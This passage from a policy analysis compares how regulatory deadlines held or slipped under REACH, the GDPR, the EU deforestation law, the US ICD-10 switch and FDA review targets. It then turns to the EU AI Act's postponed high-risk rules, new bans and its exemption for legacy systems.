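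Weak checking gave companies little reason to submit better dossiers. ECHA originally had to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each volume band. Suppose a company could avoid a €100,000 study (an invented figure) by submitting a poor excuse. If a check led only to an order to do the study, the excuse would have an expected cost of €5,000 at a 5% checking rate and €20,000 at 20%, both far less than the price of the study. Weak dossiers faced a higher chance of being checked because ECHA picked some of them deliberately. In 2018 it checked 286 registrations and asked for more information in 211 cases (Food Packaging Forum), a share that reflects this selection.

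In June 2019 the Commission proposed raising the minimum share of dossiers checked to 20% (European Commission, *Chemicals*, 2019). A joint action plan with ECHA set new deadlines for the agency itself, which was to screen all dossiers above 100 tonnes by 2023 and the rest by 2027, and to run a full check wherever data gaps prevented a judgment about the substance. By the end of 2023 ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of full registrations (JD Supra). In its 2026 report on the state of the law, ECHA noted better dossiers (EU Chemicals Platform) but still named data quality and late updates as problems (SpecialChem, *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*).

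So the filing deadline held, but good data came late, without any vote to allow the delay. A company that registered a common chemical in November 2010 with an inadequate study could go more than a decade without being asked about it. For a public that wanted to know whether the chemical was safe, this was close to a deferral. It was still better than an ordinary deferral, because ECHA had a list of who sold what and files it could check for gaps.

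### The GDPR's single date

The GDPR had no stages. The EU adopted it in April 2016, it entered into force on 24 May 2016, and from 25 May 2018 it applied to banks, hospitals, sports clubs and advertising networks.

The GDPR regulates how companies handle personal data, and they do not need official approval before they start. A company has to know what personal data it holds, have a legal ground for using it, answer people who ask to see or delete their records, sign suitable contracts with its suppliers and report most data breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Certification is voluntary. The closest the law comes to an approval step is requiring companies to consult the authority about planned uses of data that pose high risks they cannot reduce, which affects few organizations.

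The GDPR also gave no lasting exemption to existing uses of data. Its preamble says companies should bring them into line within the two years. Consent given under the old rules stayed valid only if it met the new conditions. A shop could not keep using its 2015 mailing list under 2015 law, whereas the maker of an older hip implant could keep selling it under an old certificate. This removed the incentive to rush in under the old rules just before the deadline, which did a lot of damage in medical devices.

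The GDPR allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For a large technology company the maximum could be billions of euros, whereas fines under the old directive had often been negligible.

### Readiness in May 2018

Before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May, the Ponemon Institute surveyed American and European companies for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, and about 40% expected to comply only after that date. Later that year, the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY found that fewer than half of the organizations they surveyed considered themselves fully compliant, and nearly one in five thought full compliance was impossible. Such figures depend on how strictly respondents read the law, and a privacy officer who knows it well may be less confident than a manager who doesn't. Consultants also have an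 interest in alarming results.

The authorities were not ready either. When Reuters surveyed them in May 2018, 17 of the 24 that replied said they lacked the money or the legal powers for their new job. In January, four months before the GDPR began to apply, only Germany and Austria had passed the accompanying national laws. The EU's data protection authorities published the final version of their guidance on consent in April, about six weeks before the deadline. The Commission had also proposed a companion law on cookies and electronic messages, meant to start on the same day, but Parliament and the Council never agreed on it, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

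The GDPR kept its 2018 date despite late guidance, missing national laws and underfunded authorities, which are most of the reasons the EU later gave for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. Companies could keep selling even if an authority was unprepared, and the law's main concepts were familiar enough for them to start work without guidance.

Many of them started late. Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, monitored the most popular websites in each EU country, more than 6,500 in total. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the date. Progress slowed noticeably afterwards. Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers when the law began to apply.

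### What websites did next

The best evidence of what firms did, rather than what they said in surveys, comes from *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023). It tracks the outside vendors whose technology more than 27,000 leading websites loaded when someone visited. These vendors deliver advertisements, measure audiences or host videos, and many receive personal data in the process. A website can remove a vendor quickly, and outsiders can see the change, so the data show how seriously websites took the date.

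In the week after 25 May, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, and the effect lasted only among advertising vendors, the group regulators scrutinized most.

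Websites may have expected strict enforcement, seen little of it and brought their vendors back. The exception for advertising fits this explanation well, because the threat of enforcement remained real there. But websites may also have removed vendors as a precaution and restored them once they had proper contracts and consent banners, which would be ordinary compliance. This could also explain the exception, since advertising vendors use the most personal data and would have been the hardest to bring back lawfully. Vendor counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and both probably apply to some websites.

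Fines under the GDPR came slowly. Privacy groups filed complaints against Google within days of the start date, and the French authority imposed the first large fine, €50 million, almost eight months later, in January 2019. Given Google's turnover, that was little more than 1% of the maximum. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and Ireland's fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, five years after the GDPR began to apply.

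Firms could not have known any of this in May 2018. The law set a very large maximum fine and lawyers had been warning about it for two years, but firms had no record of how authorities would use their new powers. A date can be credible on that basis only once, because firms then see how the law is enforced. By 2019 they knew that a fine usually took years and needed a complaint, and a small company could reasonably conclude that its own risk was low.

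### Why these dates held

| | REACH | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Three dates over eight years | One date for everyone |
| Work due by the date | A complete dossier, with plans for the longest tests | Lawful handling of all personal data |
| Approval before selling | None, unless ECHA objected in time | None |
| Legal consequence of missing the date | Loss of the right to sell the substance | Fines of up to 4% of turnover |
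| What came late | Reliable data | Enforcement |

Under the GDPR, a determined company could meet its obligations without waiting in a queue. The same was roughly true of REACH, although companies needed laboratories and had to cooperate with competitors, and these dependencies caused much of the contact group's work. Under REACH, a late laboratory result could be remedied without the legislature. Under the device rules, the shortage affected thousands of manufacturers at once, and only a new law could help them all.

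Missing the deadline had severe consequences under both laws, but they took effect differently. Under REACH, selling an unregistered substance became unlawful the day after the deadline, without anyone having to decide on a penalty. Under the GDPR, authorities had to investigate, reach a decision and defend it in court. Severity cannot be the main reason the dates held, because medical device makers also faced losing their market, and in their case the severity of the sanction led legislators to postpone the deadline.

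The difference was how many firms the sanction would have hit. By 1 June 2018, nearly all the companies that wanted to register under REACH had submitted something. On 25 May 2018, perhaps half of Europe's companies were in breach of the GDPR, but they kept operating because a breach did not shut a company down. Ministers did not face hospital shortages on either date, so, in Kydland and Prescott's terms, carrying out the announced policy was still the government's best choice.

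Other explanations deserve a hearing, since two cases that both held will fit many theories.

The GDPR kept many principles from a 1995 directive, so a company that had obeyed the old rules already met some of the new ones. This surely helped the GDPR's date hold, but it doesn't explain why REACH's dates held, because REACH made companies produce files on old chemicals that earlier law had mostly left alone. The medical device rules also replaced older directives covering the same products, and their deadlines were postponed.

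REACH was easier to plan for than rules on AI because the technology it covered changed more slowly. Ethanol, the substance with the most registrations in the 2018 statistics, was the same in 2018 as in 2006, so a dossier did not go out of date while a company prepared it. But online advertising changed quickly between 2016 and 2018, and the GDPR date still held. The American switch to ICD-10 codes involved no fast-moving technology and was postponed twice. No certifier had to approve the change, but hospitals, insurers and software suppliers all had to switch codes on the same day, so each could be held up by the others.

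REACH gave the smallest producers eleven years after entry into force. The GDPR gave everyone two years, one less than the original transition for medical devices, which was later extended. The length of the transition alone therefore doesn't explain why some deadlines held and others were postponed.

Politics may explain why the GDPR's date held. In March 2018, ten weeks before the law applied, newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Any politician who proposed a postponement that spring would have had to defend it publicly. This explanation is hard to rule out. If it is right, the law's design deserves less credit, because legislators could not have planned the scandal.

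REACH is a better test, because Great Britain copied it after leaving the EU. Companies had to register their substances again, with a British regulator, by three dates between October 2023 and October 2027. The duties were nearly identical, no certifier was involved, and the EU's chemicals agency in Helsinki already held most of the data. In 2023 the British government moved all three dates back by three years, after companies objected that they would have to pay a second time for access to the same studies. In 2025 the regulator's routine checks still covered only substances that had not been registered in the EU system before 2021, because transitional rules apply to the rest (HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*).

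A deadline can therefore slip even when companies are able to meet it by themselves. The British firms could have paid to comply, but the government was not convinced that a second set of files would make anyone safer. In 2010 the Commission and ECHA had no such doubts about the first set, and the largest chemical companies had already paid for it.

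## What postponing costs and what holding a date costs

Postponing a rule that prevents harm lets the harm continue until the rule applies. Firms that prepared on time have spent money earlier than they needed to, and sometimes on the wrong things. Firms that see one date move also have less reason to believe in the next. The British government was unusual in losing little when it moved its chemical registration dates, because the EU's agency already held most of the data.

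Keeping a date that much of an industry can't meet also does harm. It can cause shortages, drive small firms out of a market and push people to rush work that needs care. Legislators usually have to weigh these harms in the last months before a deadline, without knowing how many firms are ready.

### Two delays to the deforestation law

The EU Deforestation Regulation entered into force in June 2023, and large and medium firms were to comply from 30 December 2024. The regulation bans goods from land deforested after 31 December 2020. A coffee importer, for example, has to collect the coordinates of the plots where the beans grew, check the risk that forest was cleared there, and file a statement in an EU database.

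In 2024 Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, among others, asked the EU to delay the law, and farm ministers from many EU countries wanted to loosen it. That October the European Commission proposed a one-year delay, citing trading partners' worries and uneven preparation among European firms. The Commission was also late, publishing its guidance on the same day as the proposal, less than three months before the law was due to apply. It had not yet assigned countries the risk levels that affect how much checking a firm must do.

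In September 2025 the Commission asked to delay the law by another year because it feared that the database could not handle the expected number of statements. A month later it proposed instead to keep the December date for large and medium firms, with a six-month grace period, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). Parliament and the Council preferred to move the date, and agreed to do so on 4 December 2025, 26 days before the law was due to apply. The extra year would allow a smooth transition and leave time to improve the database, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation law*. Trade politics may have contributed to the delay, since the EU had promised the United States that August to address American producers' concerns about the law.

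Nestlé and Ferrero were among the large food companies that publicly opposed the second delay. Companies that have paid to trace their supplies lose an advantage when competitors can keep selling untraced goods. Puller's model predicts this kind of support for a strict rule, but the support did not decide the outcome here, just as Honda's readiness had not in 1973.

The harm to forests is hard to estimate. In 2021 the Commission expected the law to spare about 72,000 hectares of forest a year by 2030. At that rate, a two-year delay would mean losing 144,000 hectares, a little less than the area of Greater London. The true figure is probably lower, because the law would have taken time to reach its full effect and because legislators kept the 2020 cut-off. A farmer who cleared forest for cocoa in 2025 would have little to sell before the law applied, because the trees take several years to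 bear fruit, and could not sell the crop to the EU afterwards. A soya farmer, however, can sell a harvest or two from newly cleared land during the delay.

The cocoa farmer will hold off clearing land only if the new date is believable. A farmer who has watched the EU postpone the law twice may decide that it will never apply and clear the land anyway. For slow-growing crops, then, the loss of credibility may do more damage than the delay itself.

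Firms that prepared on time also paid to comply with a stricter law than the one that will apply. ESG Today's *EU Parliament, Council Agree to Simplify, Delay Supply Chain Deforestation Law* reports that the December 2025 deal requires only a single simple declaration from small producers and removes books and newspapers from the law. 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026*, a summary by the certification company SCS Global Services, puts the fall in compliance costs at 75%. That may overstate the saving for a large importer, which still has to trace its goods. But a firm that did nothing in 2024 will generally have spent less than one that followed the timetable.

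The same deal required the Commission to review the law again by the end of April 2026, eight months before the new date, so firms learned of the new deadline and of possible further changes at the same time. The review came in May and brought no further delay. In July the Commission adopted measures on which products the law covers (EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026)), leaving firms less than six months to adjust. At the start of December 2026, the law was still due to apply to large and medium firms on 30 December.

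### The American switch to ICD-10

The cost to prepared firms is easier to see in the American switch to ICD-10, because the government had to publish an estimate. American doctors and hospitals put diagnosis codes on every bill they send to an insurer, including Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. The ninth revision of the codes dated from 1979 and had about 15,000 of them. The tenth, ICD-10, has longer codes that can describe an illness much more precisely.

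In 2009 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the industry until October 2013, and it later added a year. According to HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2014), a change to the electronic format for claims had gone badly, doctors said that other new laws were stretching their resources, and surveys showed that many organizations were not ready.

The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), was adamant about keeping October 2014, according to HealthLeaders' *CMS Confirms ICD-10 Deadline* (2014). Congress overruled it. On 1 April 2014, six months before the deadline, it passed a Medicare law with a section that barred the switch before October 2015. HHS estimated what the extra year would cost:

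| Who pays | Low estimate, $ million | High estimate, $ million | Average, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial health insurers | 547 | 2,786 | 1,667 |
| Medicare | 21 | 32 | 27 |
| State Medicaid agencies | 169 | 182 | 176 |
| Hospitals and large medical practices | 422 | 3,849 | 2,136 |
| Total | 1,161 | 6,850 | 4,007 |

Most of these figures are assumptions rather than measurements. HHS assumed that a year's delay adds 10% to 30% to what each insurer or hospital had already spent or budgeted. The money pays for keeping project staff, extending contracts and testing everything again. HHS left out dentists and nursing homes for lack of data. It also gave no figure for small practices, which it thought would gain more from the extra time than they lost.

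Medicare's own costs are more informative. In 2012 HHS expected a one-year delay to cost the programme $5 million to $10 million. Two years later, it estimated that another one-year delay would cost $21 million to $32 million, because Medicare was much further along. Staff who had programmed the claims systems for the new codes had to make those systems accept the old ones for another year. A postponement wastes more money the later it comes, but legislators often learn only near the deadline how many firms aren't ready.

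The industry's readiness in 2014 is unclear. HHS wrote that organizations representing a significant majority of the industry had reported being prepared. It also cited a survey of 5,000 members of a medical coders' association, in which nearly 75% reported significant progress but only 13% said they were prepared for October 2014. The survey took place in June, after Congress had moved the date, so some employers may already have slowed their preparations. If the 13% was typical, keeping the original date could have delayed payments across the country, and HHS noted that small and rural practices depend on prompt payment.

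The new law also confused people, with some reading it as moving the date to October 2015, others as allowing a longer delay, and others as letting each organization choose its codes. HHS worried that firms without a definite date would slow or suspend their preparations. It chose the shortest delay that Congress allowed and skipped the usual public consultation so it could announce the date in August.

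### Why the 2015 date held

CMS had been testing Medicare's own systems since March 2010 and had finished changing them by October 2013, according to GAO's *International Classification of Diseases* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, so those systems do not explain the difference. But CMS had since expanded the testing it offered to outside organizations. In *end-to-end tests*, these organizations sent trial claims through Medicare's whole system to see whether they would be accepted. Medicare accepted 88% of the claims in the spring of 2015 and 87% in July, according to Health Data Management's *CMS Calls Final ICD-10 End-to-End Testing a Success*. About one in eight still failed, so a smooth start was far from certain.

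The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organization, had pushed until the last minute for a two-year period in which doctors would not be penalized for coding mistakes (HealthLeaders' *CMS* (2015)). In July 2015 it settled for less. For 12 months, Medicare's reviewers would not deny a doctor's claim solely because the code was too general, as long as the code was valid and from the right family, according to guidance quoted in a State of Michigan notice. CMS also agreed to appoint an ombudsman to sort out problems with claims (CMS (2015)).

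Doctors could use the new codes imprecisely for a year, but those who kept using the old codes got no such leniency. Medicare's systems could not accept the old codes for treatment after 30 September, and CMS told doctors in its *Clarifying Questions and Answers* (2015) that the new guidance was not a delay.

The switch to ICD-10 went well in traditional Medicare, without the feared breakdown in payments. In the first 27 days Medicare received 4.6 million claims a day, the same as before, and denied 10.1% of those it processed, against a usual 10% (CMS's *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward*). It rejected only 0.09% of claims because of invalid ICD-10 codes. These figures cover only traditional Medicare, in a month when reviewers were lenient, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the new codes were.

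In the invented example of firms learning from deferrals, every firm stopped preparing after the second deferral. In the American health industry, enough organizations kept preparing for the switch to work. Many had already paid for most of it, and each further year of delay would have cost them more.

### Shortages and exits

Holding a date does the most damage when unready firms supply something that people can't easily get elsewhere, which was the fear about medical devices in 2024. The damage is smaller for a product like coffee, because shoppers who can't find their usual brand can buy another.

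With coffee and cocoa, the loss is more likely to fall on farmers. An importer that can't get coordinates from thousands of smallholders may buy from a few large plantations instead, and may not return to the smallholders once they have the data. A strict date generally favors firms with the money and staff to prepare early. But the effect can be temporary, as it mostly was for the small vendors that websites dropped when the GDPR began to apply.

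### Drug reviews against the clock

People can also meet a deadline by doing the work badly. The most disputed evidence of this comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that finance faster reviews, and the FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. The limit is six months for drugs that offer a major advance and ten months, originally 12, for others. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs in 2008, so missing the targets put a lot of money at risk.

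In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drugs approved since the deadlines began. Of the drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. The rate for all other drugs in the study was 3%.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers, and FDA official Janet Woodcock said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready" (CTV News). Carpenter admitted in July that the study had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records also had gaps. The corrected rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others.

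Researchers usually express such a gap as an *odds ratio*, which here is the odds of a safety problem in the first group (15 to 85) divided by the odds in the second (5 to 95). The ratio is about 3.4 with the revised percentages and about 5.3 with the original ones, so the correction reduced it by roughly a third. A handful of missed warnings made this much difference because the revised rates represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other.

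The two sides also disagreed about which approvals were near a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). In Carpenter's revised figures, only 28% of approvals were near a deadline. The two sides may have counted differently, for example when a company resubmitted an application the FDA had sent back.

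In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with more data, starting with the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the likelihood had dropped almost twelvefold. Before the deadline existed, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

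They then looked at the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They suggest that reviewers run out of time for the last stage, when the FDA and the company settle the label and plan how to manage the risks. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

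One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review. The FDA can approve a clearly safe drug early, so the drugs left near the deadline may be riskier however much time reviewers have. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis omitted other obvious factors and used data containing errors. With corrected data and additional factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had defended the agency in 2008, so he was hardly neutral, but the objection is serious.

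Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) avoid part of this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that the drugs approved then have more reported side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. A drug's difficulty has no obvious connection to these dates, although reviewers might clear borderline cases before a break. Hurried approvals probably carry some extra risk, but the study's odds ratios of three to seven are too uncertain to use as forecasts.

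Europe's notified bodies are in much the same position as the FDA's reviewers. If they had managed to clear their backlog of medical devices by May 2024, under pressure from the manufacturers who pay their fees, the certificates might have been less reliable. Companies met the REACH deadlines partly by submitting poor data, though under REACH nobody had to approve the files first.

### When waiting is worth the cost

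Besides sparing unready firms, a delay can be valuable when a decision is expensive to undo and better information is on its way. Economists call this the *option value* of waiting. For example, a firm that builds a compliance system just before a regulator changes the requirements has to pay for compliance twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that guidance will appear within a year and force an industry to redo work worth 60. Waiting for the guidance then saves 24 on average. If a year without the rule does harm worth 10 and firms that have already prepared lose 8, the delay produces a net gain of 6. If the chance is only 20%, the saving falls to 12 and the delay produces a net loss of 6. The delay breaks even at 30%. This calculation leaves out any loss of credibility, which could easily cancel a gain of 6.

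The argument also holds only if the harm is small or can be repaired later. If the harm is permanent, waiting closes off an option too, because legislators can relax a rule next year but can't bring back an old forest. A delay to get better information does little good unless someone uses the time to produce it or to fix whatever made the delay necessary. There is a good case that delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules produces new information, since firms were waiting for standards, but the harm in the meantime is unknown.

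For ICD-10, waiting did modest harm. Patients got the same treatment under the old codes, and the country temporarily went without more detailed health data. But there was little to learn about the rule itself by waiting, because the codes already existed. The 2012 delay is still defensible, since the industry needed time to deal with real problems in the claims format. The 2014 delay is much harder to defend. Medicare was ready, Congress did not tie the extra year to any particular fix, and the average estimate of the delay's cost was $4 billion. CMS used the time well for testing, which may have contributed to the smooth start, but it could have offered lenient audits in 2014 without any delay.

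There was a better case that the first delay to the Deforestation Regulation would bring new information. Firms had only just received the guidance, and the Commission published its classification of countries about five months into the extra year. Some of the harm from the delay was irreversible, though the 2020 cut-off limited it. The delay failed mainly because the database was still a problem the following autumn, and legislators then had to choose between a system that might not work and a second postponement.

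EU lawmakers made better use of the second year of delay. They cut the number of statements firms must file, which should ease the load on the database, and required authorities to share information about serious technical faults. The Commission's proposed grace period resembled the Medicare leniency that helped American doctors in 2015, and it would have done more for the law's credibility than another delay. But Medicare could be lenient about details because its own system worked. If the EU database fails after 30 December 2026, even a fully prepared importer may be unable to file a statement, and authorities will have to decide whether to stop its coffee at the port.

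## When the product changes before the rules apply

The coffee that reaches European ports in January 2027 will be much like the coffee legislators had in mind when they wrote the deforestation law, but AI changes faster. A hiring tool designed in 2024 may run on a completely different kind of model by December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for recruitment and the other listed uses.

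A product that changes during a transition can cause three problems. The law's requirements may fit a product that nobody sells any more. A harmful new product may appear that the law doesn't cover. Older products may keep their exemption from the new rules while their makers go on altering them. Legislators can address the first two by rewriting the outdated requirement or adding the missing product to the law. Solving the third requires a workable line between a small change and a new product, which is hard to draw for software that its makers update every few weeks.

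### How much AI could change in 16 months

The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months. One way to judge how much AI could change in that time is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely in software. Sixteen months is 4.4 doublings, or roughly 22-fold growth if the trend holds.

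The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) had published slower estimates.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 4.4 | About 22-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 3.7 | About 13-fold |
| January 2026, all models | 197 days | 2.5 | About 6-fold |

An independent check suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% margin around 3.6 months would put the growth between about 16-fold and 31-fold. The individual horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The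 check could not rule out that METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

None of this measures high-risk systems. METR's tasks cover programming and AI research, and its chart does not show how many jobs AI can take over, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. In the November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

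Hiring is closer to those tasks than to programming. An employer learns months later whether a recruit is any good, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. A 22-fold longer time horizon therefore doesn't make a hiring tool 22 times more accurate, or any fairer. Many high-risk systems, such as credit scoring models, also use older, simpler techniques that these tests don't cover. And a model that succeeds half the time is far less reliable than the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements call for.

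The trend may change what kind of product a firm sells. The Act's requirement of human oversight suits software that ranks CVs for a recruiter to check. A model that can work alone for days could search for candidates, interview them and reject hundreds overnight. A recruiter could not review those decisions in the same way, and a provider that had prepared for the Act in 2026 would have to rethink much of that preparation.

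### New products and new bans

When the Act became law in 2024, its list of prohibited practices did not mention apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. By 2026 these "nudification" apps were in wide use. The European Parliament and Council of the EU banned both these apps and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material in the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

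The provider of an image generator breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. A person or company that uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material, so an advertising agency can make ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator without breaking the ban.

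Lawmakers drew the ban on intimate images narrowly. It covers realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not given explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or changes to the background of an existing intimate picture. Doctors may still use AI images of a patient's body for diagnosis and treatment, even in an emergency when the patient can't consent.

The bans were a quick response by the standards of EU law, applying less than thirteen months after the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the main changes in that proposal, and no new ban is among them, so Parliament and the Council seem to have added the bans during the negotiations. The bans also applied to apps already on sale, because the Act's exemption for older systems does not cover its prohibitions.

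The postponement helped because legislators could attach the bans to a bill that had to pass. If a harmful product appears in 2028, there may be no such bill. It is also too early to tell whether authorities will enforce the new bans.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, got much less attention. Certifiers that apply for approval under the Act must now state which types of AI they can assess, and one of the new codes covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The code helps determine which certifiers may assess agents but adds no requirements for agents.

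Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider describes in its instructions and marketing. A general office agent is therefore not a recruitment system just because it could read CVs. An employer that turns it into one may legally become its provider, with the same duties as a company that sells hiring software. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give that employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty with a line in its terms of use clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

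Legislators also took some products out of the high-risk class. AI in a regulated product counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people. The amendment makes clear that a feature for convenience or better performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. A manufacturer that paid to prepare such a feature for the old definition may have wasted the money.

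### The exemption for older AI systems

Article 111(2) of the Act, as explained in recital 39 of the amendment, exempts legacy AI systems. One lawful sale before the deadline also covers later units. A system that changes significantly loses the exemption and must comply in full, including an assessment of whether it meets the requirements.

The exemption is easy to obtain. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, a supplier places a system on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the EU, even free of charge. So a free pilot with one customer might be enough. The exemption also covers a company that builds a system for its own use and starts using it in time. It applies to all "operators", including the employers and banks that use a system as well as its seller.

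The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The amended article ties it to the date on which the Act's chapter on high-risk systems applies. That chapter has several start dates, and its rules on certifiers began to apply in 2025. The sensible reading is that the cut-off is the day the main duties begin, which is 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

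For regulated products, the cut-off has therefore moved by two years, while the duties have moved by only one, from August 2027 to August 2028. A lift manufacturer that first sold an AI safety system in January 2027 would have had to comply that August under the old text, but under the new text it can keep selling the system unchanged without ever complying.

Postponing the duties increases the number of exempt systems even when the cut-off date for exemption moves no further than the duties do. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados made this point about the Commission's proposal, which moved the cut-off for listed uses by 16 months. Every system first sold in those months became exempt. Suppose providers had launched high-risk systems at a steady rate for four years before August 2026. Another 16 months would add a third to the number of exempt systems. If launches had instead doubled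 every year, the number would be about two and a half times as large, and three in five exempt systems would date from the delay. Both growth rates are hypothetical, but the second is plausible for a young market.

The calculation also leaves out the launches that the cut-off encourages. Cooley expects a "compliance cliff" to push companies to launch early. Many medical device makers responded to a similar cut-off in 2021 by renewing their old certificates early.

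The EU's data protection authorities objected to this kind of exemption as early as 2021, according to the law firm Reed Smith. They returned to the subject in January 2026, in a joint opinion on the postponement that warned against delaying protection while AI is changing quickly (Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*).

Providers and users of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The amendment did not change that date, so a welfare agency that buys an exempt system in November 2027 has less than three years to make it comply. A private bank that buys a comparable system can keep using it indefinitely without complying, as long as the design doesn't change.

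### A recruitment system from 2027 to 2030

Suppose a software company sells a system that scores job applicants. The table follows it through several years of ordinary business.

| Date | What the company does | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Sells the system to one employer | Exempt, because the first sale came before 2 December 2027 |
| Early 2028 | Sells the same version to 200 more employers | Exempt |
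| Mid-2028 | Retrains the model on newer applications | Unclear |
| 2029 | Moves the system to a new underlying model | Exemption very probably ends for the new version |
| 2 August 2030 | Still sells the old version to town councils | Must comply, changed or not |

A rival that launches an identical product a month later, in late December 2027, has to comply from its first sale.

The retraining in 2028 is the hardest step to judge. The Act does not define a significant change in design, but a recital in the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to *substantial modification*. The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. An exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so nobody has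 established whether it complied with the requirements before the change. If the definition is applied literally, no change to the system could count as planned.

The design could mean the software's architecture, inputs and purpose, in which case retraining would not change it. It could also include the numerical weights that a machine-learning system learns from data, because they determine which applicants get a high score. Every retraining would then change the design, although not always significantly. The recital adds to the confusion because it requires the design to remain "unchanged" but removes the exemption only for a "significant" change.

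The reason for the retraining probably matters. If scores have become less accurate because job titles have changed, and the company retrains the model to restore its original performance, it has a good case for keeping the exemption. The case is much weaker if the company adds video interviews to the training data and the system starts to judge how candidates speak.

Under this definition, a company that has complied may have more freedom to retrain than one that is exempt. The compliant company can describe its planned updates in its conformity assessment, and they then don't count as substantial modifications. The exempt company has no assessment, but a careful one might write down its retraining plan before December 2027 and hope that an authority accepts it as a substitute.

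Moving to a new underlying model in 2029 should end the exemption on any ordinary reading, though the company could argue that it has only replaced a component and kept the same screen, inputs and purpose. That component does the scoring, and two models can rank the same applicants very differently. The company would then have to comply fully for the new version. An employer that kept the old version on its own computers could probably go on using it.

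When all customers use one copy of cloud software on the company's servers, there are no separate units, and the company switches everyone to the new model at once. It might not control when this happens, because many companies rent models from a large developer, which can update or retire them. The exemption ends when systems "are subject to" significant changes, whoever makes them, so a supplier's decision could bring a small firm under the high-risk rules at short notice.

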